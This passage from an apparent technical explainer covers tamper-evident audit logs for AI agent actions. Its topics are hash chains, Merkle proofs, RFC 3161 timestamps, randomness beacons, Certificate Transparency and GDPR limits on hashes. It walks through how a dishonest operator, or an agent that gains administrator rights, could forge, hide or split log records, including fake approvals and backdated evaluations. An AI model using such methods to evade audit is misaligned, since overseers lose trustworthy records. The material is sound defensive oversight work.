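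*Agent Flight Recorder* relies on destroying keys to delete records. It warns that deleting a record key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can compute the record key again. By the paper's formula, the master secret can also regenerate every batch key, so deleting a batch key achieves nothing while the master secret exists. To delete by batch, an operator would have to generate the batch keys at random. To erase one person's email, it would then re-encrypt the other 99 records in the batch before destroying the old batch key. It could do this without changing the log, because the hashes cover the unencrypted contents.

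Deletion is simpler when each record has its own random key and the salt is stored inside the encrypted contents. The operator destroys one 32-byte key, and the contents and the salt become unreadable together, including in backups that don't contain the key. Without the salt, even someone who guesses the record exactly can't use the remaining hash to confirm the guess. Destroying the key doesn't erase copies elsewhere, though. An auditor who opened the record in April may still have the contents and the salt, which is one reason for the IETF standard's instruction that verifiers keep the result of a check and discard the underlying data where they can.

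Deletion also deprives the auditor of evidence. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, an email whose approval record has been deleted would usually be undecidable, and a manager might welcome a deletion request that happened to cover record 417. Using a separate salt for each field reduces this conflict, because the operator can delete the recipient's name and address but keep the fields showing that nobody approved the email.

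### Whether a hash is personal data

In Europe, an operator that deletes a record's contents but keeps the hash may still be holding personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026). Under the guidelines, a hash of personal data is itself personal data, even if it was made with a salt or a secret key, so the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies to it. The EDPB adds that hashes made without either generally don't give enough protection on a public blockchain.

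Once the operator deletes the salt, the EDPB accepts that nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the hash function remains unbroken and the salt was well chosen and never leaked. It is more confident about commitments that are *perfectly* hiding, where every possible record fits the commitment equally well and no amount of computing power could single out the right one. Once the operator has deleted the data and the opening key, such a commitment is useless to anyone. However, perfect hiding weakens binding, because an operator with unlimited computing power could open the commitment as any record it liked. Binding therefore depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve.

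The guidelines are not entirely consistent about what to put on a blockchain. They recommend a commitment or a keyed hash over readable data, but a later passage advises against recording hashed personal data at all, because requests to delete or correct it are hard to honour. The EDPB states that technical impossibility does not excuse a company from complying, so an operator that has published a hash permanently must be able to make it anonymous by deleting what it holds elsewhere.

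The auditor's position is different because it may hold the hash without the salt. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft adopted on the same day, data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each could identify someone by means it is reasonably likely to use, including means it can obtain through others.

An auditor that handles the data on the operator's behalf is treated like the operator, so the hashes are personal data for both. For an independent auditor, the answer depends on whether the auditor itself has the means to identify people, and it probably does if it can ask the operator to open any record. A regulator with a legal right to the records almost certainly does, because the EDPB treats legal access to extra information as a means reasonably likely to be used. A salted hash is probably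 anonymous data for a stranger who sees only the hash and cannot obtain the salt or the record.

Operators can't settle this with a contract clause forbidding the auditor to identify anyone, because the EDPB does not treat such a clause as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. When an operator collects data from people, it must also tell them who will receive it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held that this duty applies even if the data would be anonymous for the recipient. An operator that plans to send hashes to an auditor should therefore probably name the auditor, or at least auditors in general, in its privacy notice.

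A proposed reform of the GDPR would write parts of that judgment into the legal definition of personal data, and the EDPB opposed it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. Until lawmakers settle the definition, an operator would be wise to treat its hashes as personal data, salt every one, and publish as few as possible.

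## Proving that an entry is in the log and that nothing was rewritten

An auditor could hold a separate hash for each of the million records, but the operator can also link the records so that the auditor needs only one 32-byte value to detect a change to any of them. The simplest way is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Entry 419 contains the hash of entry 418, which contains the hash of entry 417, and so on.

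Suppose the operator gives the auditor the hash of the last entry at the end of March. In April a manager changes N to Y in entry 417, whose hash then no longer matches the one stored in entry 418. The manager can correct entry 418, but that changes its hash, so entry 419 needs correcting too, and so on to the end of the log. These corrections change the hash of the last March entry, which then differs from the one the auditor holds.

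### Where a hash chain falls short

To prove that entry 417 belongs to the chain, the operator has to send data for every later entry, because the auditor must recompute each hash up to the last one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, to check one event in a log of 80 million. For a million records, the average would be about 16 MB, which is only an inconvenience.

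The bigger problem for a confidential log is that checking one entry against the chain exposes details of every later entry. An auditor who used only the chain in *Agent Flight Recorder* to check entry 417 would see the tool name and time of all 999,583 entries after it.

A chain also doesn't show whether entries have been deleted from its end. If the operator deletes the last thousand of a million entries, the remaining 999,000 still form a valid chain. Only someone who has the hash of a deleted entry, or knows how many entries there should be, can tell that any are missing.

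Anyone who has the whole chain can change an entry and rebuild the chain, because hashing needs no secret and an ordinary computer can rehash a million short entries in seconds. An operator that has the signing key can also sign the new chain, so Zhao and colleagues want an outside party to hold an earlier hash.

### Entries written before a break-in

Cryptography can do more against an intruder who takes over the logging machine partway through. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for machines that an attacker might eventually capture, such as an electronic wallet. The machine starts by sharing a secret key, *A*₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry *j*, the machine:

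1. derives an encryption key from *A*ⱼ and encrypts the entry
2. adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain
3. computes a keyed hash of the newest chain value, using *A*ⱼ
4. hashes *A*ⱼ to get the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁, and erases *A*ⱼ

An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover *A*₄₁₇, which is needed to read entry 417 or forge a replacement. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every entry. When the machine finishes a log, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so a log cut short has no valid ending.

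Schneier and Kelsey note that no security measure can protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography also cannot prevent anyone from deleting entries. It can only expose the deletion, and only once the machine next communicates with the trusted computer. They say the designer can adjust how often that contact happens, and that the machine should send its log elsewhere more often if the designer expects more frequent break-ins.

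A dishonest operator controls the machine from the first entry and can copy each key before the software erases it, so even the earliest entries are not safe from forgery. Keys that change over time therefore protect an honest operator's log from a hacker, a rogue employee or an agent that gains administrator rights, but they give an outside auditor little reason to trust the operator. If the auditor runs the trusted computer, it knows *A*₀ and could forge entries too, so the operator could blame the auditor for a disputed entry.

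Even against an intruder, an entry is protected only after the machine has processed it and replaced the key. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which an intruder gains administrator rights and uses the short delay between an event and its logging to alter the queue of entries that the machine has yet to write. Some systems also fail to protect the end of the log. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its keyed hashes unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder could delete the newest entries and replace the current keyed hash with an older one.

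Their own system, Nitro, processes each entry immediately inside the operating system and encrypts the keyed hashes it stores. Under heavy load it lost almost no entries, while the other systems they tested lost 31% to 98%. Those systems record every request that programs make to the operating system, and an agent that sends emails would rarely produce such a load.

### A tree of eight records

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log is untrustworthy from the start. They rely on auditors to keep earlier values and check new ones against them. The checks therefore have to be efficient, which a Merkle tree makes possible.

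Take a log of eight records. Let h(3) be the hash of record 3, and h(3–4) the hash that covers records 3 and 4. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left:

```
                      root
               /                \
         h(1–4)                  h(5–8)
        /      \                /      \
   h(1–2)      h(3–4)      h(5–6)      h(7–8)
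   /    \      /    \      /    \      /    \
 h(1)  h(2)  h(3)  h(4)  h(5)  h(6)  h(7)  h(8)
```

For instance, h(3–4) = H(h(3) ‖ h(4)), and h(1–4) = H(h(1–2) ‖ h(3–4)). The whole tree takes 15 hashes. Changing any record or swapping two different records changes the root.

Now suppose the auditor holds the root and the operator shows it record 3. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The auditor:

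1. hashes record 3 to get h(3)
2. combines h(3) with h(4) to get h(3–4)
3. combines h(1–2) with h(3–4) to get h(1–4)
4. combines h(1–4) with h(5–8) and compares the result with the root

If they match, record 3 was the third record in the log when the operator computed the root. To pass the check with an altered record, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along that path, which nobody can feasibly find for SHA-256.

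The auditor sees none of the other records, but it receives h(4), the hash of a single neighbouring record. If the operator hadn't salted record 4, the auditor could test guesses about its contents against that hash.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. One million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so the proof for record 417 needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, where the chain would have needed about 32 MB. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that run on people's own computers and reports proofs of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes. For their 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach cut the proof from 800 MB to about 3 KB.

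### From six records to eight

An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the log with a given root. A separate consistency proof is needed to show that April's log is January's log with new records added at the end.

Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. Six isn't a power of two, so the operator built the old tree from a group of four and a group of two:

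old root = H(h(1–4) ‖ h(5–6))

new root = H(h(1–4) ‖ H(h(5–6) ‖ h(7–8)))

The consistency proof consists of h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The auditor combines h(1–4) and h(5–6) and compares the result with the root it saved. It then uses all three to rebuild the new root. Both calculations use the same h(1–4) and h(5–6), so the first six records must be identical in the two logs. If the operator had changed record 3, the proof would need the original h(1–4) to reproduce the old root and a different h(1–4) to reproduce the new one, but it contains only one.

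These proofs are also small. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a design for public logs of website certificates, gives an upper limit on their size that works out to 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a million records. After a successful check, the auditor needs to keep only the new root and the number of records. An operator that cuts the log from eight records to six cannot pass the check, because no proof leads from the eight-record root to a shorter log.

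However, a tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder, alter the stored entries and construct a new tree. The auditor still needs a root from before the edit, but with a tree, collecting and checking roots takes little effort. If the operator sends a root every night for a 90-day quarter, linking them all takes 89 consistency proofs, which total at most 60 KB.

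Somebody has to run those checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator can tamper with the records under a particular root if it knows nobody will ever check that root. Auditors don't need to check every root, because if they pick roots at random, they will almost certainly catch an operator that tampers regularly.

An operator that sends out roots only at midnight can also rewrite each day's records until then. If it sends different roots to two auditors, neither will notice unless they compare the roots.

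### Finding every external email

Inclusion proofs work well when auditors already know which record they want. An auditor who asks for every external email also needs to know that the operator has left none out.

Crosby and Wallach's solution is what they call Merkle aggregation. Each record gets a flag showing whether it is, say, an external email. Each point higher in the tree also gets a flag, which is set if either of the two points below it is flagged. The hashes cover the flags, so nobody can change a flag later without changing the root.

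Suppose only records 3 and 6 are external emails. The operator sends those two records, along with the hashes h(1–2), h(4), h(5) and h(7–8), whose flags are all unset. The auditor rebuilds the root and sees that none of the four hashes covers a flagged record. It now knows that the log contains exactly two records flagged as external emails, without having read any others.

The same method works for other questions. If each point in the tree stores the largest payment below it, an auditor can ask for every payment above $10,000. If it stores the earliest and latest times, the auditor can ask for everything from one afternoon. The operator can also delete old records and prove that it removed only the kind it was allowed to. The operator has to choose these attributes when it starts the log, which is another reason to agree on the claim first.

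Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs submitting records set the flags honestly, but in most agent systems the operator's own harness would set them. A harness that marked an external email as internal would hide it from the search. The auditor could test for this by opening a random sample of unflagged records, but would probably miss a single mislabelled one.

### Two details that can break the proofs

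The operator computes h(3–4) by hashing 64 bytes, the two 32-byte hashes h(3) and h(4). The result looks the same as the hash of a single 64-byte record, and a dishonest operator could exploit this. For example, in January it could write a 64-byte entry whose second half is the hash of a fake approval. In April it could either reveal the entry as an ordinary record or present the two halves as hashes and "prove" that the fake approval lies one level further down, since both versions produce the same root.

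RFC 6962, the original certificate log design, and RFC 9162, which replaced it, prevent this with one extra byte. The operator puts 00 in front of each record and 01 in front of each pair of hashes:

h(3) = H(00 ‖ record 3)

h(3–4) = H(01 ‖ h(3) ‖ h(4))

A record and a pair of hashes can then no longer pass for each other.

Bitcoin's tree of payments has no such markers. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that an attacker would need about 2⁸¹ attempts to create a valid payment that can also be read as a pair of hashes, one of them belonging to a fake payment. That is a huge number, but far below the 2¹²⁸ attempts needed to find two payments with the same hash. Two other analyses it cites put the number for the same attack at 2⁷² and 2⁶⁰.

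The attack takes so much searching in Bitcoin because the payment format is strict. It would take none in a log that accepts any 64 bytes as an entry. An auditor who knows how many records the log contains can detect the attack even without markers, because the fake record's proof is one hash too long.

The other detail is how to handle logs whose size isn't a power of two. Bitcoin's method pairs any leftover hash with itself. With six records, h(5–6) has no partner, so the software hashes two copies of it together. A list of eight records in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6 produces exactly the same root. If the records were an agent's sent emails, a verifier couldn't tell from the root alone whether the agent sent six or eight.

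In Bitcoin, an attacker could use such repeats to make a valid block of payments look invalid, and other computers would then reject the genuine block too. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, developers quietly fixed the flaw after a report in 2012. A variation returned in a 2016 release, and developers found another in 2023.

RFC 9162 avoids the ambiguity by never duplicating anything. It splits the log at the largest power of two below its size, so the six-record tree above has groups of four and two. *Agent Flight Recorder* duplicates the last leaf. Its entries have sequence numbers, so a verifier that reads them would notice a repeated entry, but one that checks only the hashes would not. In either design, an operator can remove any ambiguity by signing the number of records together with the root.

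### A tamper test on 10,000 events

*Agent Flight Recorder* chains its entries and also builds a Merkle tree over each batch of a hundred. It then links the batches by hashing each tree's root *M*ₜ together with the previous result:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

If someone removes a whole batch, the next one no longer fits.

The researchers tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the last two events. They edited an event, deleted it, changed its order, or created a fork, which is a second history that starts the same as the real one and then diverges. The table shows the number of positions at which each version of the recorder caught the tampering.

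| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed only changes to the final event, because no later event holds its hash. The trees caught those changes because the recorder had already computed the batch's root. Only the outside anchor caught the forks, because each branch of a fork is a valid log by itself. The anchor is a copy of each batch's linked root, kept where the operator cannot change it.

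These scores follow from the design, and the researchers ran the test only once, so the 9 out of 10 isn't an estimate of how often a chain would work in practice. The edits were also clumsy because they left the later hashes unchanged. A competent forger would recompute those hashes, in effect creating a fork, so the last row of the table matters most to an auditor who suspects the operator.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes per event. The paper describes these figures as overhead, but its own measurements show that they are totals. Subtracting its figures for plain JSON logging leaves an overhead of about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, or 240 MB of extra storage per million events.

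The hash chain took almost all of the time, and adding the trees barely changed the median. Every hundredth event took much longer because the recorder had to finish a batch. Building the tree took about 4 milliseconds, and preparing a signed transaction for the anchor brought the total to about 30 milliseconds. An operator could prepare the transaction in the background.

These workloads were mostly synthetic, from a generator that imitated an agent using eight kinds of tool. The researchers also replayed 38 real events from a coding agent, where the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. That sample is very small and included no approvals or delegated tasks. But sending an email or calling a language model takes thousands of times longer than any of these medians, so hashing time is unlikely to stop an operator from keeping such a log.

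## Proving when a record existed

An auditor who saved the operator's January root can use it in April to detect edits. An auditor hired in April has no saved root, and can't tell whether the operator built the whole log, with a valid chain and tree, the week before. The operator can rule this out by showing the auditor a trusted timestamp issued for the root in January.

### Linked timestamps and random witnesses

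*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares digital files with laboratory notebooks. An inventor writes dated entries one after another on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank, so tampering leaves physical traces, but someone can edit a digital file without leaving any. The inventor could deposit a copy of the file with a timestamping service, but the service could then read it, and might lose or corrupt it. Sending only a hash of the file is better. The service adds the date to the hash, signs both and returns them. A dishonest service could still sign a false date for a client who asked for one.

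A timestamping service can link its timestamps to make false dates harder to issue. Suppose three companies make requests 800, 801 and 802. Certificate 801 contains the hash from request 800, and certificate 802 contains the hash from request 801. The service can't later insert another hash between them, because it has already issued those certificates to other people. It can't date a certificate in the future either, because it would need hashes that nobody has sent yet. Anyone who doubts certificate 801 can ask the next client for certificate 802, then the client after that for 803, and so on. To cheat, the service would have to invent a chain of clients longer than any challenger would be willing to check. The scheme relies on at least some clients keeping their certificates.

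Their other method needs no central service. A pseudorandom generator, which turns a short input into repeatable but random-looking output, uses the record's hash to pick *k* witnesses from a public list of clients. All of them sign the hash and the time. To get a false date, a forger needs a hash that picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of the clients would lie, finding one takes (1/*ε*)ᵏ tries on average. With one liar in ten and 30 witnesses, that is 10³⁰ tries. If nine in ten would lie, the same protection would require about 656 witnesses.

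Haber and Stornetta add that the forger must also find a plausible document that produces the hash they need. Salting removes that obstacle, because an operator can try new salts without changing the record's text. All the protection for AI logs therefore has to come from the number of witnesses.

The company Surety has used linking since 1995 and publishes its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). The standard that commercial providers now follow relies on trust in a single authority and doesn't require links or witnesses.

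### One request to a timestamping authority

That standard is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. To date its log, an operator first hashes the signed root together with the number of records. Then:

1. The operator sends the authority this hash, the name of the hash function, and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
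2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the nonce, the time, and a serial number that it never reuses.
4. The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, confirms that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate (a signed statement of who owns the key), and stores the token.

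The nonce is optional but recommended. It stops someone on the network from answering the request with an old token.

The authority learns the hash and when the request arrived. If the hash is the root of a tree of salted records, the authority can't work out the records from it. The request doesn't name the sender, and the token must not name them either, but an authority that charges for tokens will usually know which customer is asking and how often. If two tokens contain the same hash, anyone who sees both can infer that they probably cover the same data.

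An auditor who relies on the token has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the private key. A dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, can sign any date. If the key leaks, nobody can tell genuine tokens from forged ones by looking at the signature. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority's list of issued tokens might distinguish them. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would have to corrupt both.

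### What the token proves

The token proves that the data existed no later than the stated time, within the authority's margin of error. The standard policy of ETSI (2025), a European standards body, limits that margin to one second.

The token doesn't prove when the event happened. Suppose record 417 gives the time of an approval as 09:03 on 14 January, and the operator timestamps the record on 31 March. The harness wrote the January time as ordinary text, and the operator had almost eleven weeks to invent it. If the operator had obtained the token at 09:05 on 14 January, it would have had only two minutes to do so. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) keeps the event time and the token time in separate fields for this reason.

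The token also doesn't show that the record was new when it was timestamped. Someone could have written a stack of approvals in December and timestamped them one by one in January. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that if any time can pass between writing a document and timestamping it, the timestamp is evidence only against backdating.

Timestamping is still useful, because people often don't know which records will matter. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that produces many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company routinely timestamps everything, it will be too late to change those documents by the time anyone knows which ones they are. The manager who discovers in March that an agent emailed a journalist in January would also be too late to change the record. The protection fails if the operator knows immediately that a record is damaging,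 because the operator can write a false version before requesting the token.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of each AI agent run with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp token and an append-only Merkle log. In tests, the system detected all three kinds of tampering tried. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, which would then carry an accurate date, and no later check will detect that it is false.

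Tokens also can't always establish the order of events that happen close together. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, two tokens can be ordered only if their times differ by more than their combined margins of error. In Zhao and colleagues' email case, the agent logged its action three seconds after the server logged the grant, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that. If each had obtained a token with a one-second margin as it made its entry, the auditor could tell that the server's token came before the agent's, but not whether the agent's came before the gateway's.

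### Adding an earliest possible time

An operator might also present old evidence as new, for example by submitting last year's evaluation as this quarter's. To rule this out, the auditor needs to know the earliest time the record could have been created. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to show it was created after a given moment, a document must report something nobody could have predicted before then. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) compares this to a photograph of a hostage holding that day's newspaper, and compares proof of the latest possible time to a postmark.

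Computers can use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. *OConsent* (2022), a system for recording people's consent to the use of their data, can use either a beacon from the US standards agency NIST, which publishes every minute, or the hash of a new Bitcoin block. The block hash is equally unpredictable, but the block's timestamp is less exact. The miner who creates the block sets the timestamp, and other participants generally check only that it is reasonable, as *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) explains. *OConsent* puts the possible error at two hours.

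Here is how an operator could set both bounds on record 417, using a hash chain:

| Time on 14 January | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The beacon publishes a new value, and the harness writes it into entry 400 |
| 09:03, by the harness's clock | The harness writes entry 417 |
| 09:05:00, within one second | The authority signs a token for the hash of entry 450 |

Entry 417 depends on entry 400 through the chain, so nobody could have completed it before the beacon's value became known at 09:00:00. The hash in the token depends on entry 417, so the entry existed by 09:05:01. The harness therefore completed it between those two times, even if its own clock was wrong. The same value and token set the same time limits for the other 49 entries from 401 to 450.

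*Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), a proposal for making fake online identities expensive, uses a beacon and a public log's receipt time in the same way. It explicitly assumes that the log doesn't backdate entries. The earliest possible time for a record depends on a similar assumption about the beacon, because its operator could secretly share values in advance. Bennett points out that no beacon operator can prove to outsiders that it hasn't done this. He recommends combining the values of several independent beacons, so that the result is unpredictable if at least one is honest. Each beacon commits to its value beforehand, so it can't choose one after seeing the others.

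Even with perfect beacons, the five-minute window applies only to the finished entry, so the harness could paste last year's text into entry 417. Bennett, who was concerned with faked video, wanted the beacon to change the scene, for instance by telling the person on camera to touch their nose or clap. A forger would then have to fake convincing footage within the window. Text is much easier to fake, since a language model can write a plausible approval in seconds. The approach suits evaluations better. If the beacon's value determines the names and numbers in the test questions, the operator can't have collected the model's answers before the beacon published that value.

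### Timestamping two versions and showing one

On 14 January, the operator could write two versions of record 417, one with N and one with Y, and get a token for each. Both tokens would be genuine and correctly dated. In April, the operator could show the auditor whichever version suited it and hide the other. The authority wouldn't notice, because it would see only two unrelated hashes. An operator could do the same with fifty versions of an evaluation report. Brömme lists a related threat, in which someone anchors only the harmless records.

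The token's serial number only has to be unique among all the tokens the authority issues, so an auditor can't learn anything about a particular customer from a missing number.

The operator and the auditor can solve this by agreeing in advance that the operator will keep one numbered log, and that a token counts only if it covers a root of that log. The Y version then needs its own numbered entry. If the operator logs the N version as entry 417 and the Y version as entry 418, an auditor who asks for every entry about that email will find both. If the operator leaves the Y version out of the log, its token won't count in the audit. The operator can still correct honest mistakes, but only by adding a new entry. The log works like the inventor's notebook, whose pages are numbered and never left blank. Bayer and colleagues likewise recommend linking entries one after another when their exact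 sequence matters.

An operator could still keep two complete logs and timestamp both. To prevent this, the auditor can record the log's public key and first root at the start, then ask for a consistency proof with each later root. An auditor who arrives after the log has started can't do that, so the operator needs to have published its roots in one agreed place. If that place is a public blockchain, publishing the roots there also timestamps them.

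### Renewing old timestamps

A timestamp becomes harder to rely on as it ages. The authority's certificate eventually expires, and the certificate's issuer then no longer promises to keep information on whether the key was compromised. The Estonian provider SK ID Solutions uses a certificate valid for six years in its *Qualified Timestamping Service*. The Slovak provider Disig guarantees only one year of validity for the basic packages in its *Price list for qualified electronic timestamps*, though customers can buy longer validity.

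An authority may also revoke its certificate early. Under RFC 3161, earlier tokens remain valid if the authority revokes it for an ordinary reason, such as replacing the key, and states that reason. If it states no reason, they all become invalid.

Breaking a hash function casts doubt on every timestamp that used it. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic bank transfers, which remain valid once made, even if someone later breaks the hash function used to authenticate them.

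The operator can deal with these problems by renewing its timestamps before the old ones fail. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta suggested timestamping the old certificate by itself. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected this, saying that the new timestamp must cover the record and the old certificate together. Suppose an old certificate contains the SHA-1 hash of record 417, and the operator renews only the certificate. If somebody later creates a different record with the same SHA-1 hash, the renewed certificate will match both records. If the new timestamp also covers the record itself, using a stronger hash function, the false record will fail the check.

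For a whole log, the operator can hash every record again with the stronger function, build a new tree over the records and the old tokens, and timestamp the new root. A single token then renews all million records, if the operator still has their exact bytes. With six-year certificates, a record needed in a lawsuit fifteen years later would require at least two renewals. The operator should also keep the old lists of revoked certificates so a later auditor can check that each key was still valid at the time of renewal.

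### Qualified timestamps and their cost

Under eIDAS, the European Union's main law on electronic signatures and similar services, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or not "qualified". Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp, which has to come from a provider on an official EU list, shows the correct date and time and that the data are unchanged. In a dispute about the January root, the other side would therefore have to produce evidence that the date was wrong. UK law has kept the same presumption in its article on the *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*. The presumption doesn't cover whether the approval in record 417 really happened.

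*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists the technical standards for these providers. The standards require providers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, use approved algorithms, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter, test their defences against intrusion every year, and accept RFC 3161 requests over an encrypted web connection. Providers that meet the standards are presumed to comply with the law, but others can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

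Qualified timestamps are cheap. SK ID Solutions charges from €36 a month for 1,000 tokens, or 3.6 cents each, and from €3,000 a month for 500,000, or 0.6 cents each. Disig charges €500 before tax for 10,000 tokens with one year's validity, or 5 cents each.

At SK ID Solutions' prices, an operator could timestamp its root every hour for about €108 a quarter, or every five minutes for about €570. Timestamping each of the million records separately would cost about €9,000. This would leave the operator less time to fabricate each record, but it would also show the authority exactly when the agents were active.

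## Publishing the log's root hash where the operator cannot change it

A trusted timestamp reliably dates a root, but an operator can timestamp the roots of two different logs. Suppose it keeps two logs for the quarter that differ only in record 417, the January email that nobody approved, and in the hashes that depend on it. The operator shows the auditor the log that marks the email as approved (Y). It shows a customer whose contract terms were in the email the log that marks it as not approved (N), because it would rather blame the agent than suggest that an employee approved the leak.

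Each log has its own signed roots, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs verify against those roots. This is a split view, and neither the auditor nor the customer can detect it alone.

The customer and the auditor can detect that the operator kept two logs by comparing roots. If each holds a signed root for a million records and the roots differ, the signatures prove that there are two logs. If the logs have different lengths, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator can't produce. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that an operator who lies to one client has to keep serving that client the false log forever, because the client checks each new root against the one it saved. If the operator ever sends the customer a root from the auditor's log, that check fails and exposes the lie.

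The auditor and the customer may never meet, and confidentiality agreements could stop them from comparing anything. They don't need to compare roots if the operator anchors the log, which means publishing every root in one place that both of them check and that the operator can't edit.

### How public logs work for website certificates

Certificate Transparency, whose original design dates from 2013, is the best-tested example. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks that an organisation called a certificate authority has issued a certificate for the site's key. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked may issue an impostor a certificate for the bank. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) reports that such certificates usually went unnoticed before public logs existed.

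Certificate authorities submit certificates to the log. For each one, the log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that it would log all its public website certificates, including test certificates, from 1 June 2026, citing the requirements of Google's Chrome browser.

Anyone can run a monitor, which downloads every certificate, recomputes the root and compares it with the root that the log's operator signed. Monitors also search for certificates that a website's owner never asked for, so that the owner can have them cancelled.

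Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to take part. Since version 135, Firefox has refused to connect to a site whose certificate lacks enough receipts, essentially two (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Chrome's security engineers also monitor the logs, checking in near real time that each one is available, includes the certificates it should, and stays consistent. They aim to respond to problems within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

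Only some of this applies to confidential AI records. A monitor can still check that an AI operator's roots are consistent with each other, because that requires only hashes. But it can't read the records' contents, so it can't recompute the root from them or search them for suspicious entries. The auditor has to do both, and may open only a sample.

### A log destroyed by one flipped bit

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of the certificate log Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the signed one. Ayer reported the mismatch on a public mailing list the next morning and traced it to entry 65,562,066. The company running the log found that one bit had changed before it signed the root, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Ayer confirmed the one-bit change by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until one result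 fitted the tree.

Nobody could repair the log. To make the entry match the wrong hash, the company would have had to break SHA-256. Publishing a corrected root would have created two signed roots for the same number of entries, which monitors treat as proof of tampering. The company made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

Websites kept working because their certificates carried receipts from several logs. Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have at least one receipt from a log that was in good standing when the browser checked the certificate. They also required two to five receipts, depending on the certificate's lifetime, from logs that were in good standing when the receipts were issued. Chrome dealt with the failure of a later log, Yeti 2025, in much the same way. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) gave about two weeks'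 notice of a cut-off date. Receipts from before that date still count if the certificate has another from a log that Chrome hasn't retired.

Such failures are fairly common. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log's useful life. In six of those 16, the log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it to the tree. In another four, the log had inconsistent signed roots, as it would in a split view. Ayer attributes all four to mistakes. One company reused a log's key for a test log, another accidentally connected a test log to live data, which ruined two logs, and a third mishandled a recovery.

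Some log failures have ordinary technical causes. Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that entries had gone missing from a log after its database became overloaded. Ayer recommends storing entries in fixed files rather than in a database, and issuing a receipt only after signing and storing a root that covers the entry. Newer log software has also had bugs. One put wrong data at two positions in a log run by IPng, which retired the log in September 2025 and replaced it.

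An AI operator caught with two conflicting roots could plausibly blame a test server. Browsers retire a certificate log in this situation whatever the operator intended, because other logs hold the same certificates. But an auditor who rejected an operator's only log would lose the evidence for the whole period. To avoid this, the operator could register its roots with two independent services from the start, and the audit contract could state what happens if the roots conflict.

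### Witnesses who co-sign roots

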